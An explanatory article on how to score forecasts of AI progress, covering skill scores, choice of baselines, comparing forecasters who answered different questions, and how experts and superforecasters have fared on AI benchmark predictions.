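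Someone who beats a well-chosen trend has foreseen a change of pace, and much of the disagreement between AI optimists and pessimists is about such changes. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage scored his own predictions and got a Brier score of 0.22, a skill score of 0.12 against even odds. He says he did best on familiar subjects and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on a few bullish experts. Scoring him against a trend would give him little credit for the extrapolations and would show what his other knowledge added. The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament have scored simple algorithms alongside the human participants.

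### Crowds and markets

A prediction market's price reflects what many people with money at stake believe, so beating it is much harder than beating a formula. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the price on the market Polymarket when forecasts are due. They subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the market's instead of dividing one by the other, so anyone who copies the price gets zero. If the price implies 60%, the forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the errors are 0.16 and 0.04, so the forecaster gains 0.12. The equivalent skill score would be 0.75. Subtraction keeps the measure proper even on a single question, because forecasters can't influence the market's score.

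Copying is a concern on ForecastBench, where AI systems see the market price for some questions before they answer. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Such a model would look skilful against a baseline of even odds, although its accuracy would come almost entirely from the traders. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the benchmark's forecasters with the prices. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The median superforecaster and one AI system came close.

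A small gain over a strong reference can still be impressive. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which sports prediction markets had errors only 3% smaller than those of a statistical model based on home advantage and each team's record of wins. That model had improved on a cruder one, based on home advantage alone, by 0.8 percentage points, and the markets improved on it by a further 0.4. The markets' extra information therefore improved the forecasts half as much as knowing which teams were playing and how good they were.

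Markets are hard to use as a baseline for AI progress because few of the important long-range questions attract much trading, and nobody can retroactively create a price for a survey question from 2016. Traders also read expert surveys and developers' announcements, so a market price already includes some of the forecasts that an analyst might want to test against it. A market baseline is therefore better suited to testing whether a developer knows something the public doesn't than to testing whether the developer was a better guide than the experts.

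### The case for an expert survey

For that second question, the reference should be the experts' own forecast. Many readers would otherwise believe the experts, and a skill score against a survey shows whether they would have done better to believe another forecaster. Specialists also know things that base rates don't capture, such as which research methods have stalled. Unprecedented events may have no base rate. Nobody can count how often machines have taken over an occupation like AI research, for example, but a survey can still supply a probability.

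Surveys are also public and dated, so respondents cannot quietly improve their answers later, and a rival forecaster cannot choose afterwards which of their remarks to compete against. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), for example, provides the full list of questions, the definitions and the results, including some that the organisers left out of their paper.

An expert survey starts to go out of date the day people answer it. A forecaster who responded to the latest AI Impacts results on the day they were published had 21 months of news that the respondents lacked. The baseline also depends on how the questions are worded. And researchers choose whether to respond, so respondents' views on AI may differ from those of the many who did not reply.

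The most serious objection is that a survey may be too easy to beat when progress is fast. A forecaster who understood none of the tasks could have copied the 2022 survey, moved every date earlier, and earned a positive skill score on the nine tasks that AI achieved early. Moving every date later would have worked just as well if progress had stalled. When a survey errs in one direction, forecasters who lean the other way get credit, even if they lean that way on every question.

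It helps to score the survey itself against a simpler reference. Because a skill score is one minus a ratio of errors, the ratios multiply:

1 − skill(A against C) = [1 − skill(A against B)] × [1 − skill(B against C)]

Suppose a developer's forecasts have a skill score of 0.2 against an expert survey, and the survey has a skill score of −0.5 against the base rate. The developer's score against the base rate is then 1 − 0.8 × 1.5, or −0.2. The developer beat the experts, but the base rate was more accurate than both. This calculation works only if all the scores come from the same questions.

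### A human baseline from 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute and Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, are arguing about a different kind of ageing baseline, the superforecasters' answers in ForecastBench. ForecastBench covers events in general, so it provides little evidence about forecasts of AI progress, but its reference also consists of human answers given at one time. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, some of its questions come from prediction markets, and the system generates others automatically from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. New questions appear continually, but the superforecasters answered theirs in July 2024.

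In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Another team had made the same claim about its own system eight months earlier, in *AIA Forecaster* (2025).

Good Judgment objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline has stayed fixed since 2024. It also said that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their predictions, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its forecasters are better, but people with no such stake raised similar points. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute noted in a report on a survey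 of its own expert panel that the fixed baseline, the many data-heavy questions and the repeated AI attempts may exaggerate the AI systems' ability. One respondent pointed out that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck.

The frozen baseline is a bigger problem here than in the AI Impacts surveys. A rival can still answer the 2016 survey's questions, but today's AI systems face different questions from those the superforecasters answered, so the organisers have to adjust the scores for difficulty. The adjustment adds uncertainty, which makes it easier to claim that a model is "statistically indistinguishable" from the humans.

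A better design is to renew the human forecasts regularly. In each round of Metaculus's tournament, professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. The two groups are therefore also close when the baseline is fresh, which suggests that the Forecasting Research Institute's conclusion may be roughly right even though its baseline is old. The professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

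Good Judgment described its superforecasters' lead over AI in a flattering way. Early in 2026 it wrote that they were "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI system on market questions, citing scores of 0.40 and 0.59. The AI system's error was almost 50% larger than theirs, but with the AI system as the reference, the superforecasters' skill score is 1 − 0.40/0.59, or 0.32.

### How mixing questions creates false skill

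Even a sensible base rate can mislead if it covers too many kinds of question. Hamill and Juras showed this for weather forecasts in *Measuring forecast skill* (2006). Forecasters who know only that one place is rainier than another have no skill at either place, but they appear skilful if an analyst pools the two places and uses their joint average as the reference.

The same thing can happen with questions about AI. Suppose there are 50 questions about whether a benchmark record will fall, of which 90% resolve yes, and 50 about whether a government will pass an AI law, of which 10% resolve yes. A forecaster who gives 90% on every benchmark question and 10% on every law question has a Brier score of 0.09. Forecasting the pooled base rate of 50% on every question scores 0.25, so the forecaster's skill score is 0.64 against the pooled rate, but zero against the separate rates for each kind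 of question. A second forecaster who gives 80% and 20% does worse than the separate rates on both kinds, with a Brier score of 0.10 and a skill score of −0.11 against those rates, but still has a skill score of 0.60 against the pooled rate.

Murphy's formula counts all of this apparent skill as resolution, because the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones. But anyone who could tell a question about a benchmark from a question about a law could have done the same. Whether that deserves credit depends on the purpose. It doesn't when choosing between a developer and a panel of experts, because both know the difference.

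Pooling seems to matter in practice. In Grilo's figures, Metaculus's community prediction beat his rule based on earlier questions when all AI categories were combined. But in one series of seven questions, the rule scored 0.144 and the community 0.203, which gives the community a skill score of −0.41. The community also did slightly worse than the rule in another group of seven, on AI milestones. Seven questions are too few to establish a real weakness, but the pooled score doesn't show that the community's advantage was uneven.

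### Choosing the reference in practice

When comparing developers, forecasters and surveyed experts, the analyst should use the survey as the main baseline, because readers want to know how the other groups compare with the experts. The analyst should also score the survey itself against a base rate from earlier questions of the same kind or, for quantities that grow, against a trend. If the survey scores worse than these, beating it is little evidence of forecasting skill. Where a market price from the day of the forecast exists, it is a useful additional baseline.

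Analysts should publish their choices before the outcomes are known, including the version of the survey question, the method of combining answers and the period used for the trend. Forecasts made after the survey should be compared with either a newer survey or a reference updated with the same news. For mixed sets of questions, the analyst can give each question the base rate of its own category, then add up the errors of the forecast and of the reference separately before dividing the totals. Publishing the plain error scores for every forecast and reference, question by question, lets readers calculate skill scores against a different baseline if they prefer one.

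## How can forecasters be compared when they answered different questions?

A skill score only makes sense if the forecast and its reference cover the same questions. Developers, forecasters and surveyed experts rarely answer the same ones. For example, OpenAI's 2028 target and the LEAP experts' median of 2050 refer to different achievements. Even when two groups answer the same question, they often answer it months apart.

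### How raw averages mislead

This example uses six invented questions. On the three easy ones, nobody thinks the event is likely, and it doesn't happen. On the three hard ones, opinions differ, and the event happens.

| | Each easy question | Each hard question | Questions answered | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% → 0.01 | 60% → 0.16 | 1 easy, 3 hard | 0.1225 |
| Forecaster B | 20% → 0.04 | 50% → 0.25 | 3 easy, 1 hard | 0.0925 |
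| Survey median | 30% → 0.09 | 40% → 0.36 | all six | 0.225 |

Forecaster A is more accurate than forecaster B on both easy and hard questions, but has a worse Brier score because A answered more of the hard ones.

On ForecastBench, for example, the superforecasters' median forecast has a Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, according to Dominus. The market price scored 0.100 on the same questions, so the superforecasters' skill score against it is 0.17 (our arithmetic). The price scores 0.077 across the benchmark's whole pool of market questions. Comparing the superforecasters with that figure would make them seem slightly worse than the market, because their questions were harder than average.

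### Scoring only shared questions

The simplest remedy is to drop every question that somebody skipped. In the invented example, A, B and the survey all answered one easy question and one hard one. On those two, A scores 0.085, B 0.145 and the survey 0.225, which gives A a skill score of 0.62 against the survey and B 0.36. The ranking is now right, but this method discards eight of the 14 answers, and with real AI forecasts it may discard all of them.

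The organiser of a new contest can prevent the problem by requiring everyone to answer every question. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this for AI models and filling any gaps with a neutral forecast. A model that skipped a market question received the crowd's forecast, and one that skipped a question generated from a database received 50%. An analyst could similarly fill a developer's gaps with the survey's forecast. That would pull the developer's skill score towards zero, so skipped questions would earn no credit.

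### Pairwise relative skill

Epidemiologists faced the same problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 28 models that predicted weekly deaths in the United States. Some models covered more weeks or states than others, and the number of forecasts per model ranged from 9,660 to 15,460. The researchers left small territories such as Guam out of the overall averages because the almost complete absence of deaths there was easy to predict, and including them would have favoured the models that covered them.

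To compare the models, they used pairwise relative skill. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, set out the steps:

1. For each pair of forecasters, take only the questions both answered and divide one's average error by the other's.
2. For each forecaster, take the geometric mean of these ratios, which means multiplying them together and taking the root that matches their number.
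3. Divide each forecaster's result by the baseline's result.

In the example, A's error on the four questions shared with the survey is 0.1225 and the survey's is 0.2925, a ratio of 0.42. The ratio of B to the survey is 0.0925/0.1575, or 0.59, and the ratio of A to B is 0.085/0.145, also 0.59. We also include each forecaster's ratio with itself, which is 1, so that the method reproduces the ordinary ratio of errors when everybody answers everything. The geometric means are then:

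A: (0.42 × 0.59 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

B: (0.59 × 1.71 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 1.00

Survey: (2.39 × 1.70 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 1.60

Dividing by the survey's 1.60 gives 0.39 for A and 0.63 for B, where lower is better. Subtracting each result from 1 gives a skill score. The table compares them with the alternatives.

| Method | A's skill against the survey | B's skill against the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 0.46 | 0.59 |
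| Each forecaster against the survey on the questions they share | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Pairwise relative skill | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| If everyone had answered all six questions | 0.62 | 0.36 |

The pairwise method comes closest to the full comparison because it also uses the direct contest between A and B.

The geometric mean matters because the ordinary average of error ratios can make each of two forecasters look worse than the other. If a forecaster has half the reference's error on one task and twice its error on another, the ratios average 1.25, which suggests that the forecaster is 25% worse. Swapping the forecaster and the reference also gives 1.25. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 1 in both cases. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting software, points out that with the geometric mean, the final ranking does not depend on the choice of baseline.

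The best of the COVID-19 models was an ensemble that combined the others' forecasts. Its relative error was 0.61, which is a skill score of 0.39 against a baseline forecast that deaths would stay at the previous week's level. Cramer and colleagues found that the rankings were robust to changes in how many forecasts a model needed to qualify.

The method still needs a good deal of overlap. Bosse and colleagues advise comparing only forecasters who answered at least half the questions, and the COVID-19 study required forecasts in at least 60% of the weeks. No developer has answered close to that share of the questions in an expert survey. A broad survey could at least connect a developer who predicts revenue with a forecaster who predicts benchmark results, since each would share some questions with the survey. But the comparison would assume that each would do about as well, relative to the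 survey, on the questions they didn't answer as on the ones they did. That is doubtful if people mostly make predictions where they feel sure.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Another approach is to estimate how hard each question was and subtract that from each forecaster's error. For market questions, ForecastBench's main leaderboard estimates difficulty as the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Forecasters therefore lose little for being wrong on a question where the market price was also badly wrong.

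Questions without a market price need a different estimate. One method, a two-way fixed-effects model, treats each error as the sum of a part for the forecaster and a part for the question, and finds the values that best fit all the answers together. For the six invented questions, it estimates A's error as 0.164 below the survey's and B's as 0.074 below. The true gaps over all six are 0.14 and 0.08, so the model ranks them correctly but overestimates A's lead. It assumes that a hard question adds the same error for everyone, but in the example hard questions increased the survey's error more than A's.

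The same assumption also causes errors in real data. Dominus found that for each additional unit of squared error the market had on a question, the average forecaster had only about two-thirds of a unit more. Subtracting the market's whole error therefore favours people who answered questions on which the market had large errors. The effect was negligible for the superforecasters, because their set also contained fewer nearly settled questions and more in between.

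Metaculus's peer score adjusts for question difficulty using the other participants' forecasts. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and that of each other person who answered the question. Suppose an event happens after three people gave it probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%. Their peer scores are about 49, 6 and −55, which add up to zero. If an outcome surprises everyone equally, they all score zero. But a mediocre forecaster can get a good peer score by answering questions that attract weaker forecasters.

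The Forecasting Research Institute tested several methods on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. Dominus reports that rankings from the difficulty-adjusted Brier score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the peer score, 0.78 for a Brier skill score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score, which unsurprisingly came last. However, the institute chose the difficulty-adjusted score for ForecastBench, which it runs, and a simulation can favour a method whose assumptions it shares.

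### Matching the dates

Two forecasters who answer the same question on different days have different information, so ForecastBench gives humans and AI models the same due date. It also records market prices when it creates the questions and again ten days later, when forecasts are due. On 3,175 questions, the older prices had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer ones 0.0767. Someone who knew nothing about the subjects could therefore get a skill score of 0.09 relative to the older prices by copying the newer ones (our arithmetic).

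The gap was much larger for COVID-19 deaths, where forecasts made four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts made one week ahead. If an analyst used the four-week forecasts as the reference, the one-week forecasts would have a skill score of about 0.43 just because they were made three weeks closer to the outcome.

The analyst should compare both sides' forecasts as they stood on the same date. For a website such as Metaculus, which keeps a history of its crowd forecast, the analyst can look up the value on the day the survey went out. For other forecasters, the analyst should use the last prediction they had published by then. Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey answered in December 2024, so the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario came too late for a fair comparison with them. If the dates cannot match, the experts should get the later one, so that newer information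 cannot explain a rival's better score.

The deadlines have to match as well. In the COVID-19 study, the models' errors grew as they predicted further ahead, but the no-change baseline's errors grew faster, so 19 models beat the baseline at four weeks, compared with 11 at one week. A forecaster who made only long-range predictions could therefore look more skilful than an equally good one who made only short-range predictions.

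### Questions that settle early

Many questions about AI ask whether something will happen by a certain year. Such a question can settle early only as "yes", because "no" can't be confirmed until the deadline. Scoring only the questions settled so far therefore favours forecasters who expect fast progress.

Suppose that on 1 January 2026 an expert survey gives each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030, while a forecaster who expects fast progress gives each of them 80%. Ten of the events happen every year, so 50 happen by the end of 2030, exactly the total the survey implied.

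| When and what the analyst scores | Outcomes counted | Fast forecaster's Brier score | Survey's Brier score | Fast forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027, settled questions only | 20 yes | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| End of 2029, settled questions only | 40 yes | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| End of 2030, all questions | 50 yes, 50 no | 0.34 | 0.25 | −0.36 |
| End of 2027, all questions, using forecasts for that date | 20 yes, 80 no | 0.174 | 0.160 | −0.09 |

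For almost five years, the forecaster who expects fast progress appears highly skilled, but the skill score turns negative when the deadline arrives. Collecting more settled questions before then doesn't help, because the questions that settle early all favour that forecaster. Rewording the questions wouldn't help either, because "Will this benchmark remain unbeaten until 2030?" can settle early only as "no", which also favours people who expect fast progress.

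The remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to score every question at a fixed date, whether or not the event has happened. This requires a probability for that date, so we assumed that both sides spread their probabilities evenly over the five years, which gives 32% and 20% by the end of 2027. It is better to ask for probabilities at several dates from the start. For questions generated from databases, Karger and colleagues asked for eight forecasts per question, with deadlines from seven days to ten years away.

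Levermore's scoring of the 2016 survey is free of this bias because he judged all 32 tasks at the same date and counted the 22 unachieved ones against anyone who had expected them. The nine early successes that Alexander found on the 2022 list need more care, because a forecast could be proved too late as soon as AI achieved the task, but could be proved too early only after the predicted date had passed.

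ForecastBench originally compared forecasts on unsettled market questions with the crowd's current estimate. In the invented example, a well-informed crowd at the end of 2027 would give each of the 80 remaining events a 37.5% chance. The fast forecaster's average error would then be 0.1525 and the survey's 0.0625. The difference of 0.09 is the same as at the end of 2030, but the skill score is −1.44 instead of −0.36. Comparing forecasts with a probability leaves out the error that even a perfect forecaster makes on uncertain events. This omission cancels out when the analyst subtracts one average from the other, but not when the analyst divides them.

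### When a ratio rewards hedging

Dividing by the reference forecast's score can also give forecasters a reason to hedge, that is, to report a probability they don't believe to improve their expected score. The contest described earlier paid out on skill for a single question with a reference forecast of 90%, so someone who believed 50% did best by reporting about 99%.

When the reference is a survey, the best report in such a contest follows a simple rule, which comes from minimising the expected ratio:

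odds to report = odds believed × (survey's odds)²

If the survey gives an event a 20% chance, its odds are 1/4. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50% has odds of 1, so their best report has odds of 1/16, or about 6%. The contest would reward this forecaster for reporting a lower chance than the experts did, despite believing the chance is higher.

The meteorologist Murphy found that forecasters gain much less from hedging when the organiser calculates one skill score for a collection of forecasts. With 100 or more forecasts, the score is approximately proper. Our own calculation for the same beliefs agrees. If the contest adds up the errors before dividing, a forecaster who believes 50% on every question does best by reporting about 45% when there are ten independent questions, and 49.6% when there are 100.

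*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) states that skill scores give forecasters the right incentives. This doesn't contradict Murphy, because the paper defines the skill score with expected errors, so the denominator is a fixed number that no single outcome can change. In a contest with a few dozen questions, a single outcome can still change the denominator.

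Subtracting the forecaster's error from the reference's, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov do with market prices, avoids the problem even for one question. The peer score has the same advantage. Differences also work with the logarithmic score, for which Pohle and colleagues say a skill ratio makes no sense. They still prefer ratios for reporting results, because a difference of 0.02 means little to most readers, while a 20% reduction in error is easy to understand. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) describes a compromise, the Winkler score, which rescales the differences so that they cannot exceed 1. Its sign still shows who did better.

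Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys and developers who gave dates in interviews weren't competing for a skill score, so this kind of hedging cannot have distorted their forecasts. An analyst can safely use ratios to describe how they did.

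## How accurate have experts and superforecasters been about AI?

Experts and superforecasters answered the same questions over the same months in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so their forecasts can be compared directly. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October with 169 participants. The experts specialised in the risks it covered, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts because it also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change one another's minds.

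By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Those 38 covered AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, as well as renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons.

### A tie over all subjects

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The institute expressed accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely the participants' scores were spread. The most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the scores followed a bell curve, a participant that far above the middle would have done better than 57% of the others (our arithmetic). A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82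 standard deviations below the middle participant, which corresponds to the 3rd percentile.

These figures can't be converted into skill scores, because a standard deviation measures the spread between people, not the size of their errors. But a near-tie implies that neither group would have much skill relative to the other over the 38 questions.

Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, a no-change forecast and a trend forecast. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between experts and superforecasters. Even the median showed only weak signs of beating the no-change forecast and no signs of beating the trend forecast.

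The algorithms' success is weak evidence about AI forecasting, because the institute pooled results across all subjects. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change must have done badly. For example, the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, was 68% in June 2022, and OpenAI's GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

### A gap on AI

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to each actual outcome. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. The Olympiad question was about the year an AI system would first reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. We calculated the last column and the geometric means.

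| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| **Ordinary average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** | |
| **Geometric mean** | **21%** | **7.5%** | **2.8** |

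The geometric mean suits this comparison because the logarithmic score sums the logarithms of the probabilities. On a typical question, the experts gave the outcome 2.8 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would put the experts about 1.04 ahead on the logarithmic score.

This lead may overstate how much more accurate the experts were. The benchmark figures are probably the chances that each group gave to a score *at least* as high as the one achieved. If so, someone who had been certain that every benchmark would reach 100% would look perfect. A fair score would also penalise forecasts that were too high, which would require each group's full range of predictions. Still, the superforecasters' figures are low enough to show a real problem, because results fell in the top 10% of their expectations on three of these four questions, and a well-calibrated forecaster should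 see that about one time in ten.

The Olympiad question can be scored with an ordinary Brier score if it is treated as a yes-or-no question with a deadline of 2025. The experts' squared error was (1 − 0.086)², or 0.835, and the superforecasters' was (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955. With the experts as the reference, the superforecasters' skill score is 1 − 0.955/0.835, or −0.14. Both groups did much worse than a forecast of even odds, which would have given an error of 0.25.

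A skill score of −0.14 looks like a small deficit given that the experts thought the event almost four times as likely. The Brier score barely distinguishes between two low probabilities when the event happens, because both errors are close to the maximum. The logarithmic score separates them more clearly, giving the experts a lead of 1.32 on this question. It is more useful when it matters a lot whether a forecaster calls a coming event very unlikely or extremely unlikely, as it could for someone preparing for dangerous AI capabilities.

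The 2025 deadline also favours the experts, because the event that settled the question occurred that year. At the end of 2024, the superforecasters would presumably have been ahead, because the event had not yet happened and they had given it a lower chance. But their lead would have been at most about 0.007 in squared error, whereas the experts led by 0.12 a year later (our arithmetic).

### How the tie and the gap fit together

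The experts also expected more change than the superforecasters in climate technology, but there, expecting more change made them less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Based on absolute error, the superforecasters' skill score against the experts is 0.25 on hydrogen and 0.47 on carbon capture (our arithmetic).

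The experts may not have understood their subjects better than the superforecasters did. Specialists may tend to expect their own field to advance quickly, while superforecasters tend to expect little change. That would explain both results, because expecting fast progress made forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Alternatively, the AI experts may have known something useful that the climate experts didn't. A handful of questions is too few to distinguish between these explanations.

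The table also has few AI questions, so an overall tie is compatible with a large gap on AI. If the experts had led on four of the 38 questions by 0.12 in squared error, as they did on the Olympiad question, the superforecasters could have drawn level by leading by 0.014 on each of the other 34. A lead that small would be hard to notice on a single question.

Accuracy on the resolved questions also did not indicate whose forecasts about the distant future to believe. The institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, meaning that the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

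The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' squared error will be 0.15 larger than the experts', and if he doesn't, it will be 0.008 smaller. The superforecasters would therefore have the lower expected error only if the true chance were below 5% (our arithmetic). But if he doesn't, their skill score relative to the experts on this question will be 0.99, because the score uses the ratio of the two errors, which makes a tiny absolute difference look like near-perfect skill.

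Another 2030 question concerns the cost of the most expensive training run, the computation that produces an AI model. Both groups predicted only about $100 million to $180 million, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author expected a cost above $1 billion by 2025. A reader who looked up the question in the tournament's report commented that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and moved down after discussion, while the superforecasters moved up by less. If the final forecasts prove far too low, the discussion will have made the experts less accurate on this question.

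### Earlier contests

The same benchmarks had already surprised superforecasters before the tournament began. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, arranged a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict what the scores on MMLU and MATH would be a year later. The next table gives the results that Planned Obsolescence reported. We calculated the skill scores from absolute errors, using the 2021 score as the no-change forecast.

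| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score in June 2022 | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% | 0.54 |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% | 0.14 |

The superforecasters correctly expected progress on both benchmarks, so they beat the no-change forecast. They predicted about half of the improvement on MMLU but only about a seventh of the improvement on MATH, where they had considered even a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Extrapolating the trend might not have helped with MATH, because its creators had observed that scores rose very slowly as models grew and thought that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

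It isn't clear that specialists would have done better. Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, and he thought most of his colleagues expected even slower progress. A year later he published much more accurate predictions for July 2023. The actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so his median was slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU. But he had just seen a year of rapid progress on both, and two results from one person are weak evidence that researchers in general had learned to predict it.

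Steinhardt also argued in 2023 that machine-learning researchers had forecast these two benchmarks reasonably well in the tournament. If the probabilities of 21.4% and 25% refer to scores at least as high as those achieved, they are consistent with his assessment, because results with those probabilities should be only mildly surprising.

A broader contest on Metaculus, the AI Progress tournament, suggests that forecasters can underestimate progress on benchmarks without underestimating AI progress overall. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned the tournament in 2019 and offered prize money. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of new research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

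Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested Metaculus's weighted aggregate forecast for bias. For each question, he found the percentile of the forecast at which the true value fell. The 80th percentile, for instance, meant that forecasters had given an 80% chance to a lower value. Over many questions, an unbiased forecast should produce percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, and this one did when he pooled all the categories.

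The spread was even because opposite errors cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but that could have been chance. When they overestimated, the true value fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th.

Prieto raises the possibility that AI systems improve surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while their effects on the world lag behind, but questions how relevant some of the other indicators were. The question about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, for example, mostly concerned machines that run scientific simulations and do little AI work. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, the releases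 of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The AI forecasts were not very accurate. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions about quantities. About 70% of the AI forecasts scored above zero, the score for treating every permitted value as equally likely. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder than usual or may have attracted less careful forecasters. He found no sign that accuracy fell as the time to resolution grew, or that it rose with the number of participants.

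An earlier Metaculus series, with a mix of leading forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on its 11 resolved questions about quantities and showed no bias. The participants answered different questions, so the better score may not be due to who took part.

### Forecasts since late 2025

Some forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, can now also be checked against outcomes. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute asked panelists to predict the best score an AI model would achieve in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

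The benchmark's problems change over time, and models may do worse on later sets, but the institute will resolve the question at 33% or more. The median expert's forecast was therefore too low, although the final number isn't known yet.

The size of the experts' error is less certain because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the hard section had only 15 problems. Each problem was worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the institute asked the question, the best models had solved one problem each and three between them. If the no-change forecast is one solved problem and the final result is 33%, the median expert's skill score is about 0.28 (our arithmetic). Any higher result would reduce it. The experts predicted that scores would rise but missed most of the increase, much as the superforecasters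 had with MATH in 2021.

One recent group made smaller errors. People who answered a survey about 2025 for the website AI Digest were badly wrong on only one of five benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP's panelists predicted METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, the length of software task that an AI model completes four times out of five. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions,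 with more than seven months of the year left.

The medians imply that the panelists expected progress to slow down. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. That is close to the pace from 2019 through 2025, when time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that more recent measurements showed a doubling every four months. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months starting in April, it would reach 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

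The next table shows how the median expert would score against both simple forecasts for three possible results, using absolute error. We calculated all the figures ourselves.

| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts' skill against no change (1.5 hours) | Experts' skill against the four-month trend (6.4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 5 hours | 0.54 | −0.14 |
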